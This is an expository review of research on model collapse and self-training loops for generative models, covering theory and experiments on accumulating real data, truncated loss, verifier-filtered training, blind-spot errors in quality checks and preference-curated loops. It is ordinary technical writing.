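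The two results differ because the teams hold different things fixed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the amount of data per round, T, and increase the number of rounds. Each generator learns from the data, so a larger T makes all of them more accurate, and the error in the formula falls towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the generator's error, which stays the same however much data the generator supplies. Sampling errors in a language model are more like the first case because they shrink as the training set grows, while a fixed habit, such as a preference for certain phrases, is more like the second.

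The second formula applies whether a machine or a person produced the data. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data that deviate from the distribution used for testing, so examples that people consistently mislabel would impose the same kind of limit.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on simple stories written by Mixtral, had it write more stories, and trained new models on mixtures of the two sets. Even moderate amounts of GPT-2's text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but they saw a clear plateau only in small networks trained on handwritten digits.

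The same paper also found that a larger model is not always safer. Larger models trained only on GPT-2's stories did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion tokens but worse above 30 billion. The theory predicts such a reversal, since a large model with plenty of data can fit the generator's errors more closely. However, the largest model tested had only 204 million parameters.

Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean an error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean an error that stops falling before it reaches the level that real data would allow. An error that settles at 1.6 times its first value counts as collapse only under the second definition. Neither definition covers loss of variety, which was the main concern in the *Nature* paper. If collapse means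 losing both quality and rare content, the face generator trained on accumulated data showed a mild form of it, although its error rose only slowly.

### Three rounds on OLMo-2

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 200 million parameters. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, EACL 2026) used larger ones, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models with public training data. In each round, the current model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It wrote either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

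The table shows the average over six standard tests. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the model's text to be better training data than text from the original pretraining collection.

| Model and length of real opening | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Generated text judged better, rounds 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 10.8%, 1.4% |
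| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 7.8%, 1.4% |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 19.1%, 12.9% |
| 13B, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 18.0%, 7.4% |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 12.3%, 2.5% |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 19.4%, 14.8% |

The losses were small, at most 2.2 points after three rounds, but the average fell in every round of all six series. The text got worse much faster than the test scores did. A longer real opening slowed that decline, probably because each passage then started from something a person had written.

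The scores may have changed so little because a billion tokens is a small amount compared with the trillions in OLMo-2's original pretraining. The experiment also continued pretraining on plain text rather than fine-tuning on questions and answers, so it shows little about loops such as I-SHEEP, in which the model writes answers to prompts and training restarts from the base model.

Nakamura and colleagues checked that the training settings were not to blame. With the same settings and a billion tokens from the collection used in the next stage of OLMo-2's training, the 7B model rose to 60.6 and the 13B model stayed at 65.3. Training on this real text therefore left the 13B model only 0.8 points above its score after one round of training on its own unprompted output. They also report that the 7B model rose to 66.3 after a billion more tokens of its original pretraining text, which is hard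 to believe because the same kind of training left the 13B model at 65.1.

Filtering by perplexity did not raise the model's average score above its starting point. The 7B model wrote three billion tokens, and the team tried keeping only the third that was most predictable to the model, the middle third or the least predictable third. After one round of training, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.9 before training and 59.5 after training on unfiltered text. The first two filters may have prevented most of the first round's loss, but differences this small could be noise, and the team did not test the filters over several rounds.

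The cause of the decline is less clear. Nakamura and colleagues measured variety by how similar the generated texts were to one another, and found no consistent link with the test scores. They attribute the decline to poor quality instead. They conclude more broadly that unaided self-training degrades a model, and that successful loops depend on the outside knowledge people build into them. The experiment supports the first claim for plain text but does not test the second, because it included no loop with verified data or carefully designed prompts.

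### One outside data point per round

In June 2026, news reports suggested that a tiny amount of real data could prevent model collapse. Tom's Guide covered the finding in *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026), and Live Science reported that a single human-made data point was enough, even if AI had generated all the rest. The study behind these reports appeared in *Physical Review Letters*, with a preprint titled *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025). It concerns much simpler models than those in chatbots.

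These models are exponential families, a broad class of statistical distributions that includes the normal distribution and the toss of a biased coin. Suppose a model estimates a coin's chance of heads, generates M tosses from that estimate, fits a new estimate to them, and repeats the process. Each round moves the estimate a little at random, with no change on average. Eventually the estimate reaches 0 or 100 percent and stays there, because every later toss comes out the same. Jangjoo and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood leads to this kind of outcome throughout the class when the model is trained only on its own data.

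Now add one toss of the real coin to every round. Its influence is about 1/M, which looks negligible if M is a million. But the random movement also shrinks as M grows, because its variance per round is proportional to 1/M. The pull towards the real coin and the spread caused by sampling therefore stay in balance however much generated data there is. With m outside data points per round, the long-run probability of finding the model at parameters θ is:

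probability of θ ∝ e^(−2m · D(θ))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one.

A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. If a model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads and gets one real toss per round, the formula implies that its estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. With 10 real tosses per round, the typical error is about 11 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 3.5. The model does worse on rare events. If an event has a true chance of one in a thousand and the model gets one real observation per round, the formula implies that, with very large generated samples, the model will put the chance below one in a million about 97 percent of the time.

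The news reports also leave out that the outside data point is added in every round. One real example at the start would not be enough. King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), says that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect depends on the model and the outside data. They found that a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values, can also prevent collapse in some models. With the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, a prior did not prevent collapse, and the average count still fell to zero until the team added outside data.

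King's College London reports similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and describes tests on larger networks as future work. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes. The study therefore gives a reason to keep adding real data when training language models, but it doesn't estimate how much is needed.

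### Ignoring the most predictable tokens

Another approach changes the training method instead of the data. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, described a method from a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The method and figure match those in *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025).

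Truncated cross-entropy relies on a model giving higher probabilities to its own text than to text it has not seen. In ordinary training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Truncated cross-entropy sets this loss to zero when p is above a threshold, usually 0.9, so a token with a probability of 0.95 adds nothing to the loss. Training therefore concentrates on less predictable tokens, which should help preserve rare content. The threshold must be chosen carefully, because in a simulation with a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variance, but with 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

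Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on two models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the team added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share thus fell from 100 percent at the first stage to about 15 percent at the sixth. On Wikipedia text, the averages over tests of grammar, common sense and factual recall were:

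| Model and training loss | First stage, human text only | Sixth stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 65.9 | 59.4 | −6.5 |
| Llama, truncated | 67.8 | 61.1 | −6.7 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 67.6 | 60.6 | −7.0 |
| Gemma, truncated | 68.9 | 61.5 | −7.4 |

The truncated loss gave better scores at both stages, but scores fell just as much between the stages as they did without it.

The figure of 2.3 comes from a different test. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested whether Llama could pick the true continuation over a false one for passages from the first portion of the data, which the models had rewritten at every stage. They defined failure as accuracy below 75 percent, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Accuracy fell below that threshold between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, and after about three rewritings with the truncated loss. This is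 evidence that the method helps a small model retain particular facts for longer. But the exact ratio depends on the threshold, and the paper's own conclusion gives it as 1.7.

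## How much outside checking a training loop needs

A training loop can get an outside signal from added real data or from a check on the model's own answers. The check may need only a yes or no for each answer. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that a loop can approach perfect accuracy even if most of the answers it receives from outside are wrong, as long as a reliable check can identify the model's own good answers.

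### The procedure and the theorem

The loop uses a fixed set of prompts and two kinds of outside help. A quality check marks each of the model's answers as good or bad. A weak labeller, which could be a person or another model, answers any prompts it receives and gets at least a fraction β of them right. Nobody needs to know which ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model answers every prompt k times.
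2. For each prompt with at least one good answer, the developer keeps a good one.
3. The weak labeller answers the remaining prompts, and the developer keeps all its answers, right or wrong.
4. The developer adds both sets to the data from earlier rounds and trains the next model on everything.

Each checked answer has a weight of 1 in training, while the labeller's answers in a round share a total weight of α. With N prompts and a target error of ε, the theorem asks for this many rounds T and samples k:

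T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

k ≥ (2 log T + log N)/β

With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the final model's error rate on the prompts is then at most ε. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, the labeller is right 10 percent of the time (β = 0.1), and α and ε are both 0.05. The first formula gives 36.9 + 20 + 1 = 57.9, so 58 rounds are enough. The second gives (8.1 + 9.2)/0.1 = 173.3, so the model needs 174 samples per prompt in each round, or about 101 million answers over the whole run. If the labeller is right only 1 percent of the time, the figures rise to 570 rounds and 2,191 samples.

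The proof starts from a model that gets everything wrong. In the first round, the labeller answers 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts correctly. The next model learns those answers but still fails on the other 9,000 prompts, and the labeller answers 900 of those correctly. After 37 rounds, only about 200 prompts have never been answered correctly.

The labeller's wrong answers stay in the data but lose their influence. As the list of failed prompts shrinks, each new label gets a larger share of the fixed weight α. If a prompt receives two wrong labels and then a right one, the right one has 37 percent of that prompt's weight, so the next model gives the right answer 37 percent of the time. Even in the worst case, the model gives the right answer 10 percent of the time, and the chance that none of 174 samples contains it is about one in 90 million. Every later round then adds a checked answer with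 a weight of 1, and these answers soon outweigh the old mistakes.

Amin and colleagues based the proof on boosting, a method that builds an accurate classifier out of many poor ones. AdaBoost, the best-known version, trains a classifier that is slightly better than guessing, increases the weight of the examples it got wrong, trains another, and finally combines all their votes. The loop similarly focuses the labeller's effort on prompts the model fails. Unlike boosting, which trains weak learners on good data, it trains a strong learner on weak data.

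### Five rounds with Gemma 2 2B

Amin and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The labeller was the original pretrained model, which had a fixed number of attempts to divide among the problems it received. All figures are percentages:

| Training | GSM8K training problems solved within 8 attempts | GSM8K test | MBPP test |
|---|---|---|---|
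| None | 62.6 | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human-written answers, one round | 74.4 | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| All of the model's own answers, five rounds | 39.3 | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Its correct answers only, five rounds | 72.8 | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Correct answers, plus labels for random problems | 78.3 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Correct answers, plus labels for failed problems | 84.3 | 44.6 | 32.8 |

Checking made the largest difference. After five rounds without it, the model was worse than when it started, but with checking it matched a model trained on human-written solutions. The labeller's answers added 7.5 more points on the GSM8K test, probably because filtering cannot supply an answer that the model never finds. Sending the labeller failed problems instead of random ones accounted for 2.6 of those points. Doing so brought no benefit on the test for MBPP, which has only 374 training problems.

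The researchers gave the labeller more help than the theorem requires. In the version shown here, they used the answer key to return all its correct solutions to a problem, and returned a wrong one only if there were no correct ones. In a harder version, they mixed its correct solutions with an equal number of wrong ones, and the GSM8K score was 43.8. They also continued training from the latest model on new data alone, whereas the theorem assumes retraining on all the data so far.

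### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a learner that reproduces the proportions in its data exactly, however small they are. In the worked example, each label in the first round has a weight of five millionths, which would barely affect a real model. Amin and colleagues say the theorem allows α to be arbitrarily close to zero because the learner is idealised.

The guarantee covers only the prompts in the training set, so a model that had memorised one right answer to each would satisfy it. On MBPP, gains on the training problems largely failed to carry over to the test problems. Adding labels for failed problems raised accuracy on the training problems from 62.6 to 69.0 percent, but raised test accuracy by less than a point. After training on human-written programs, the model solved 92.5 percent of the training problems but scored lower on the test than it had before training.

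The labeller must also keep answering a fraction β of the remaining prompts correctly as those prompts get harder. Amin and colleagues expect human labellers to do much worse once they have answered the easiest problems. In their experiment, the labeller's accuracy stayed fairly steady on GSM8K but fell on MBPP, even though the labeller had more attempts per problem as the list shrank. They suggest that an improving model could help human labellers keep up by giving them nearly correct drafts to fix.

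If β did hold steady and the check also worked on the labeller's answers, the loop would be unnecessary. The developer could keep sending the labeller the prompts that still lacked a right answer, save the right answers, and then train the model once. With β = 0.1, 29 passes would cover 95 percent of the prompts. Amin and colleagues raise this objection and reply that automatic checks are easier to build for a model's own answers, which come with reasoning in a familiar form. This reply is less convincing for mathematics problems with known answers, where the same check works on anyone's solution.

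### Errors that pass the filter

The most important assumption is that the quality check is perfect. Even Nemotron-4's reward model was wrong on 13 percent of hard chat comparisons. Some of a filter's mistakes are random, but others recur whenever an answer has a certain flaw (a blind spot).

In this example with invented numbers, 60 percent of a model's answers are right at the start, 30 percent are wrong in ways the filter usually catches, and 10 percent are wrong in ways it usually misses. The filter keeps 90 percent of the first group, 10 percent of the second and 95 percent of the third. The next model reproduces whatever mixture the filter kept.

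| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60.0% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 83.6% | 77.7% |
| Visible errors | 30.0% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Blind-spot errors | 10.0% | 14.3% | 15.6% | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| Share of this model's answers that the filter keeps | 66.5% | 87.1% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 91.1% |

The first round removes most of the visible errors, so accuracy jumps. After that, the slow growth of blind-spot errors has the larger effect, and accuracy falls. The ratio of blind-spot errors to right answers rises by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, in every round, and by round 34 these errors outnumber the right answers. The filter's acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that figure would think the model was steadily improving.

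Long-run accuracy depends on the share of blind-spot errors the filter keeps. If it kept 90 percent, the same share as for right answers, accuracy would level off at 85.7 percent. If it kept 85 percent, accuracy would reach 91 percent by round 10 and continue to rise.

A blind spot in the check would also interfere with Amin and colleagues' procedure, because once a wrong answer passes, its prompt counts as solved and never reaches the labeller. Drawing many samples makes this more likely. If a wrong answer that always passes appears on average once in 100 samples, it has an 83 percent chance of appearing at least once in 174.

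*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar dividing line for reinforcement learning with an imperfect verifier. It depends on this difference:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In its model, wrong answers disappear if J is positive and come to dominate if J is negative. In the illustration, the filter accepts 90 percent of right answers and at first 31 percent of all wrong ones, so J is 0.90 − 0.31 = 0.59. But it accepts 95 percent of the blind-spot errors, so J for those alone is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05. A verifier can therefore have a positive J overall while one kind of error becomes more common.

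*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked for this with real program tests that some wrong programs pass. The share of such programs drifted down in one of its three sets of runs and stayed flat in the other two, and a continuation to twice the length was also flat. In one run with a good overall score, nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in certain predictable tasks. Real blind spots may be less harmful than the one in the illustration, but training did not reliably remove them.

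### When an imperfect filter is good enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give a condition for success in a single round. They study yes-or-no questions for which the generator's answers are wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited generated data, the outcome switches at:

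p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The new model becomes perfectly accurate if p, the generator's error rate, is below p*, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above p*. When p is below p*, right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering. Without a filter, right and wrong answers are kept at the same rate (φ = ψ), so p* is 0.5. A filter that keeps 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones raises p* to 0.75, so the new model still becomes perfectly accurate if the generator is wrong less than three quarters of the time.

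The formula uses one value of ψ for all wrong answers, so it doesn't account for blind spots. At the start of the illustration, the generator is wrong 40 percent of the time, which is below the filter's p* of 0.74, so the formula predicts complete success. But if the blind-spot errors all concerned one type of question, they could make up most of the answers to those questions, and the new model would learn them.

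In simulations with limited data, a weak verifier worked best with about 10,000 selected examples, and more data made the result worse. Training too long on a weak teacher's labels has a similar effect.

Feng and colleagues trained a small generative transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, five numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space. After training on 200,000 examples, the model's answers were within 1 percent of the truth for 20.2 percent of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4 percent of matrices. But choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity gave an accurate answer for only 19.2 percent, so the model could often produce a good answer without being able to pick it out.

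They then trained new models on up to 10 million of the generator's answers. Without checking, even 50 times the original amount of data produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. They also tried verifiers that kept every right answer and let through a random share of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, when the verifier let through about 54 percent of the wrong answers.

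According to the formula, a generator that is wrong 80 percent of the time should need a p* above 0.80, so the filter did better than predicted. One likely reason is that the formula was derived for yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers to a question are the same. Eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, so the right answer can still be the most common one even when most answers are wrong. Majority voting also benefits from scattered mistakes.

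### A verifier weaker than the generator

Nothing in the formula requires the verifier to be good at the task itself. It only has to keep right answers often enough compared with wrong ones. Feng and colleagues' second experiment suggests that general ability can be a poor guide to this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

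- The best filter compared each summary with the human one and kept those with the most words in common. Training on the top eighth gave a better model than training on all the human summaries.
- Llama 2 itself, keeping the summaries it found most predictable, also produced a model better than the generator.
- A fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, did about as well as random selection when it chose by the same rule.

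The stronger model was therefore worse at filtering. Feng and colleagues suggest that its judgements fitted Llama 2's writing less well, and that Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from. Perplexity filtering had not raised OLMo-2 above its starting score, but here each summary came with a real article, and many of the articles were new to the model, so choosing summaries also meant choosing articles, which brought in outside information.

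Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a verifier that was smaller than its student. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with reinforcement learning. Normally the reward is the share of a program's tests that pass. In two runs, a language model instead read the program and predicted which tests would pass. Scores with the real tests were:

| Source of reward | Best score | Share of the possible gain |
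|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 | – |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 53% |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 93% |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 100% |

A weaker verifier can evidently help a stronger model, though here the model achieved only about half of the possible gain. Each judge had only one run, and the two differed in both the number and the kinds of mistakes they made.

Random mistakes did much less damage. Plesner and colleagues swapped passes and failures in the test results for every answer to some of the prompts. With 20 percent of prompts reversed, the average score late in training was within one point of normal training. With 30 percent it was two points lower, and from 40 percent it dropped sharply. Reversed results push the model in the wrong direction. When 20 percent of the pushes are wrong, they cancel an equal number of the right ones, so on average 60 percent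 of the useful signal remains.

The pattern of mistakes also mattered. At a 10 percent error rate, reversing every result for a prompt gave a best score of 0.891, while reversing single test results independently gave 0.854. The team drew new random mistakes each time a prompt came up, so these experiments don't cover a checker that repeatedly makes the same mistake.

### Where a biased verifier leads

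Feng and colleagues studied one round of selection, and Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their setup, a linear regression model generates data, a verifier rejects examples that conflict with its estimate of the true parameters, and the next model is fitted to the rest. The verifier's estimate is centred on a point θ_c, which may differ from the truth. They prove that, apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the model's distance from θ_c by at most ρ, a factor below 1. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges to θ_c.

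A biased verifier can make a model's improvement either level off or reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, but the verifier is centred on 9 and each round halves the model's distance from 9. A model that starts at 7 moves to 8, 8.5 and 8.75, so its error falls steadily from 3 towards 1. A model that starts at 12 moves to 10.5, 9.75 and 9.375, so its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A stricter verifier brings the model to 9 sooner but does not change where it ends up.

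In a 60-round simulation, the regression did settle at the verifier's centre. A second test used an image generator trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the generated ones. The generator's error on a standard measure of image quality fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without the filter, the images degraded badly. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving sooner, and some of these verifiers made it worse. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from information about real images that the generator had never seen, which reached it through the verifier's selections.

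Yi and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model, to summarise news over 15 rounds. The filter kept the 12.5% of summaries closest to the human-written ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered training brought no lasting gain. The filter used the human summaries directly, so a biased verifier probably did not cause the plateau. The model's small size or the fixed set of articles may have limited the scores.

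### Stricter checking and fewer examples

The strictest possible verifier is not always the best, even when it is accurate. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows why in a regression analysis. The model adds random noise to its predictions, and the verifier accepts any answer within a tolerance δ of the true value. The verifier measures the error exactly, so blind spots do not affect the result.

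The noise helps the model learn. Suppose a model predicts 8 where the right value is 10, and the verifier accepts answers from 9 to 11. Without noise, the model answers 8 every time and the verifier always rejects it. The model then trains only on questions it already answers well, so it learns little. With some noise, a few answers fall within the accepted range, and training on them raises the prediction. With too much noise, very few answers are accurate enough to keep.

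When the noise is larger than both the tolerance and the model's initial error, and enough examples pass, the expected error after one round is proportional to about:

(d/n) · (δ/s)⁴ + d · δ · s/m

Here n is the number of real examples used to train the first model, d the number of inputs, m the number of generated examples and s the size of the noise. The first term is the error inherited from the first model, and the second is the error from the noise. Halving δ cuts the inherited error to a sixteenth but also halves the number of accepted examples. If the noise is smaller than the tolerance, and the tolerance is smaller than the model's error, the inherited error stays at about d/n and checking hardly helps.

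The formula applies when training updates the whole model, but developers often update only some of the parameters to save compute. The frozen parameters then keep their errors, and training needs many accepted examples to average out the effect of those errors. In this case, as the tolerance gets tighter, the error first falls and then rises.

For repeated rounds in which the whole model is updated, Sheen and Zhou prove that, if the tolerance is tight enough, each round multiplies the remaining initial error by at most 2(δ/s)⁴/9. A sampling error proportional to d·δ·s/m remains, but it does not build up over rounds. With a loose tolerance, where δ is much larger than s, removing even a fixed share of the initial error takes a number of rounds at least proportional to (δ/s)². If the tolerance is ten times the noise, this is at least on the order of 100 rounds.

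They also tested one round on real data, predicting how similar people would rate two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. The first model learned from 2,048 rated pairs and generated 32,000 scores, and the verifier kept only those within a set tolerance of the human rating. Of 11 tolerances between 0.04 and 3.8, an intermediate one gave the lowest error, whether training updated all the coefficients or only half of them. Noise in the human ratings may have contributed to this result. But when the researchers fixed the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a tight tolerance worked best, so strict checking had probably done worse in the first comparison mainly because it left too few examples.

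## What repeated filtering does to variety and to weak skills

A filter that never accepts a wrong answer can still make a model worse at some tasks, because it affects which topics the next training set covers. A model that writes its own practice problems tends to write the kinds it already solves well, so its weak skills get less practice.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B Instruct write new problems in the style of GSM8K, then fine-tuned it on the accumulated data. The model's estimated mastery rose in skills it already had, such as handling data and money, and fell in weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. The team reports the same pattern in physics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

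Such a change may not show up in an average score. In the team's main comparison, the model's GSM8K score fell only from 78.3 to 78.0 percent after five rounds of training on problems written this way.

### Estimating skills from right and wrong answers

Luo and colleagues used DINA, a method from educational testing, to estimate the skills. A language model first tags each problem with the skills it requires. DINA assumes that a test-taker with all of those skills answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and one who lacks any of them 10 percent of the time. It then estimates how likely the test-taker is to have each skill from their right and wrong answers.

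Suppose three problems require only algebra, and the model solves one of them. The probability of this result is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if the model knows algebra and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if it doesn't. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the estimated mastery of algebra is 10 percent.

These estimates can exaggerate small changes. On problems that require a single skill, each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine and each wrong answer divides them by nine. If a model went from 52 right answers out of 100 to 48, its estimated probability of mastery would drop from almost 100 percent to almost zero. Luo and colleagues treat the estimates as a rough guide for choosing data, not as calibrated measurements.

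### KITE: practice where the model is weak

Their remedy, KITE, has two stages. In the first, the current model writes 2,000 new problems aimed at the skills it seems to lack. To make the problems less formulaic, KITE multiplies the probability of each possible next token by its rank to the power of 0.75, then rescales. For three tokens, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent become 45, 38 and 17 percent.

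The second stage keeps 500 of the problems. The model answers each problem ten times, and KITE measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns higher probability. The score is meant to be low when the answers share one meaning and higher when they have several. KITE discards the lowest-scoring fifth, where the model is either right or confidently wrong, and the highest-scoring fifth, which may be beyond its ability. However, the formula scales the differences by their median for each problem, so ten paraphrases of one answer can look as varied as ten conflicting answers.

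A stronger outside model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, then checks and corrects the answers. Each round restarts from the same initial model and trains on human-written examples plus all the generated data so far. The table gives average scores on four reasoning tests after five rounds:

| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 59.5 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 57.2 |
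| Human-written only | 71.9 | 60.7 | 47.5 | 44.5 | 58.4 |
| Human-written plus Self-Instruct | 71.5 | 60.0 | 46.7 | 43.9 | 57.6 |
| Human-written plus KITE | 72.9 | 61.5 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 59.2 |

KITE raised scores by about two points over the initial models, but human-written data alone raised them by about one. KITE's advantage over rival methods was clearest on GSM8K, and Luo and colleagues claim no significant improvement on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

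They also ran Llama 3.2 3B for nine rounds. Its scores rose in every round on all four tests, but by less each time, so the loop was approaching a plateau.

Diagnosing weak skills contributed most. Without it, Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2, slightly below its starting score. But the team did not estimate the skills again after training with KITE, so the results don't show whether algebra and scheduling recovered.

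Luo and colleagues argue that gpt-5-mini's knowledge does not explain KITE's lead, because the same model labelled the answers for every synthetic-data method. Self-Instruct used this labeller and still did worse than human-written data alone. However, KITE sends the labeller problems that the student finds difficult, where correct answers from a stronger model help more. Some of the gain may therefore be ordinary distillation, as the paper acknowledges.

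### Why top-scoring answers take over

KITE keeps problems from the middle of its scale, whereas most preference filters favour whatever scores highest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a training loop repeatedly favours high scores. In each round, a user sees several answers from the current model and picks one. The chance of picking an answer is proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score. This rule extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two answers. The next model trains only on the picked answers.

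If the user chooses among a very large number of answers, the next model's probability for an answer x is:

p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the current model's answers)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. After t rounds, their ratio is:

p_t(A) / p_t(B) = p_0(A) / p_0(B) · e^(t · (r(A) − r(B)))

The gap between the scores is multiplied by the number of rounds, so any lead, however small, eventually wins. Suppose a model gives answer A 10 percent of the time and answer B 90 percent. A's share then changes as follows:

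| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 1 point higher | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 94% | 99.96% |
| A scores 0.1 points higher | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| A scores 1 point higher, and half of each training set is original data | 10% | 17% | 23% | 27% | 32% | 34% |

A smaller lead only delays the result. With a lead of 0.1 points, A reaches 99.96 percent after 100 rounds instead of ten. Answers that tie exactly for the top score keep their original proportions relative to each other, and all other answers disappear. Sampling error also reduces variance without any filter, but that loss slows as samples get larger, while the loss from filtering happens even with unlimited data.

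Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of this selection give the same result as one run of reinforcement learning in which the penalty for drifting from the original model has weight 1/t. Repeating a mild filter ten times therefore, in effect, cuts that penalty to a tenth of its first-round value.

They also prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Improvement therefore depends on the model still producing answers of differing quality, and selection reduces those differences. This is one reason to expect a plateau even when the judge is perfect. Giving users fewer answers to choose from slows this process, because choosing between two can at most double an answer's share in one round, but it does not change the end point.

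Filtering by a score can favour some categories even when the score isn't based on category. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of image, and kept images that a classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the label. The classifier was more confident about some categories than others, so their proportions became steadily more unequal. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the classifier's average confidence still rose before levelling off.

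### When tastes follow the model

People's preferences can also change as they get used to a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, account for this by shifting users' preferences slightly towards the model's average output after every round. Without real data, the model can then settle on any option that starts far enough ahead, and users come to prefer it.

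In the main test, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures per round and simulated users selected 5,000. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real pictures made up 90 percent of each training set, the mix stayed close to even in both cases.

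The choice of real data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 percent of the output while users preferred aeroplanes:

| Real pictures in each training set | Share of training set | Lowest share among the four after 20 rounds | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 5.9% | 41,000 |
| Even mix | 80% | 9.7% | 65,600 |
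| Mix chosen to protect the four | 33% | 8.4% | 44,043 |

Real data chosen to cover what the filter misses can be as useful as a much larger amount of general data. KITE similarly targets weak skills with new problems.

The theory is of little help in deciding how small the synthetic share should be. Wei and colleagues prove that the system always reaches the same end point if that share is small enough, but with this experiment's settings, their formula requires it to be below one part in ten billion. They describe their constants as worst-case values, and the experiments worked with far more synthetic data.

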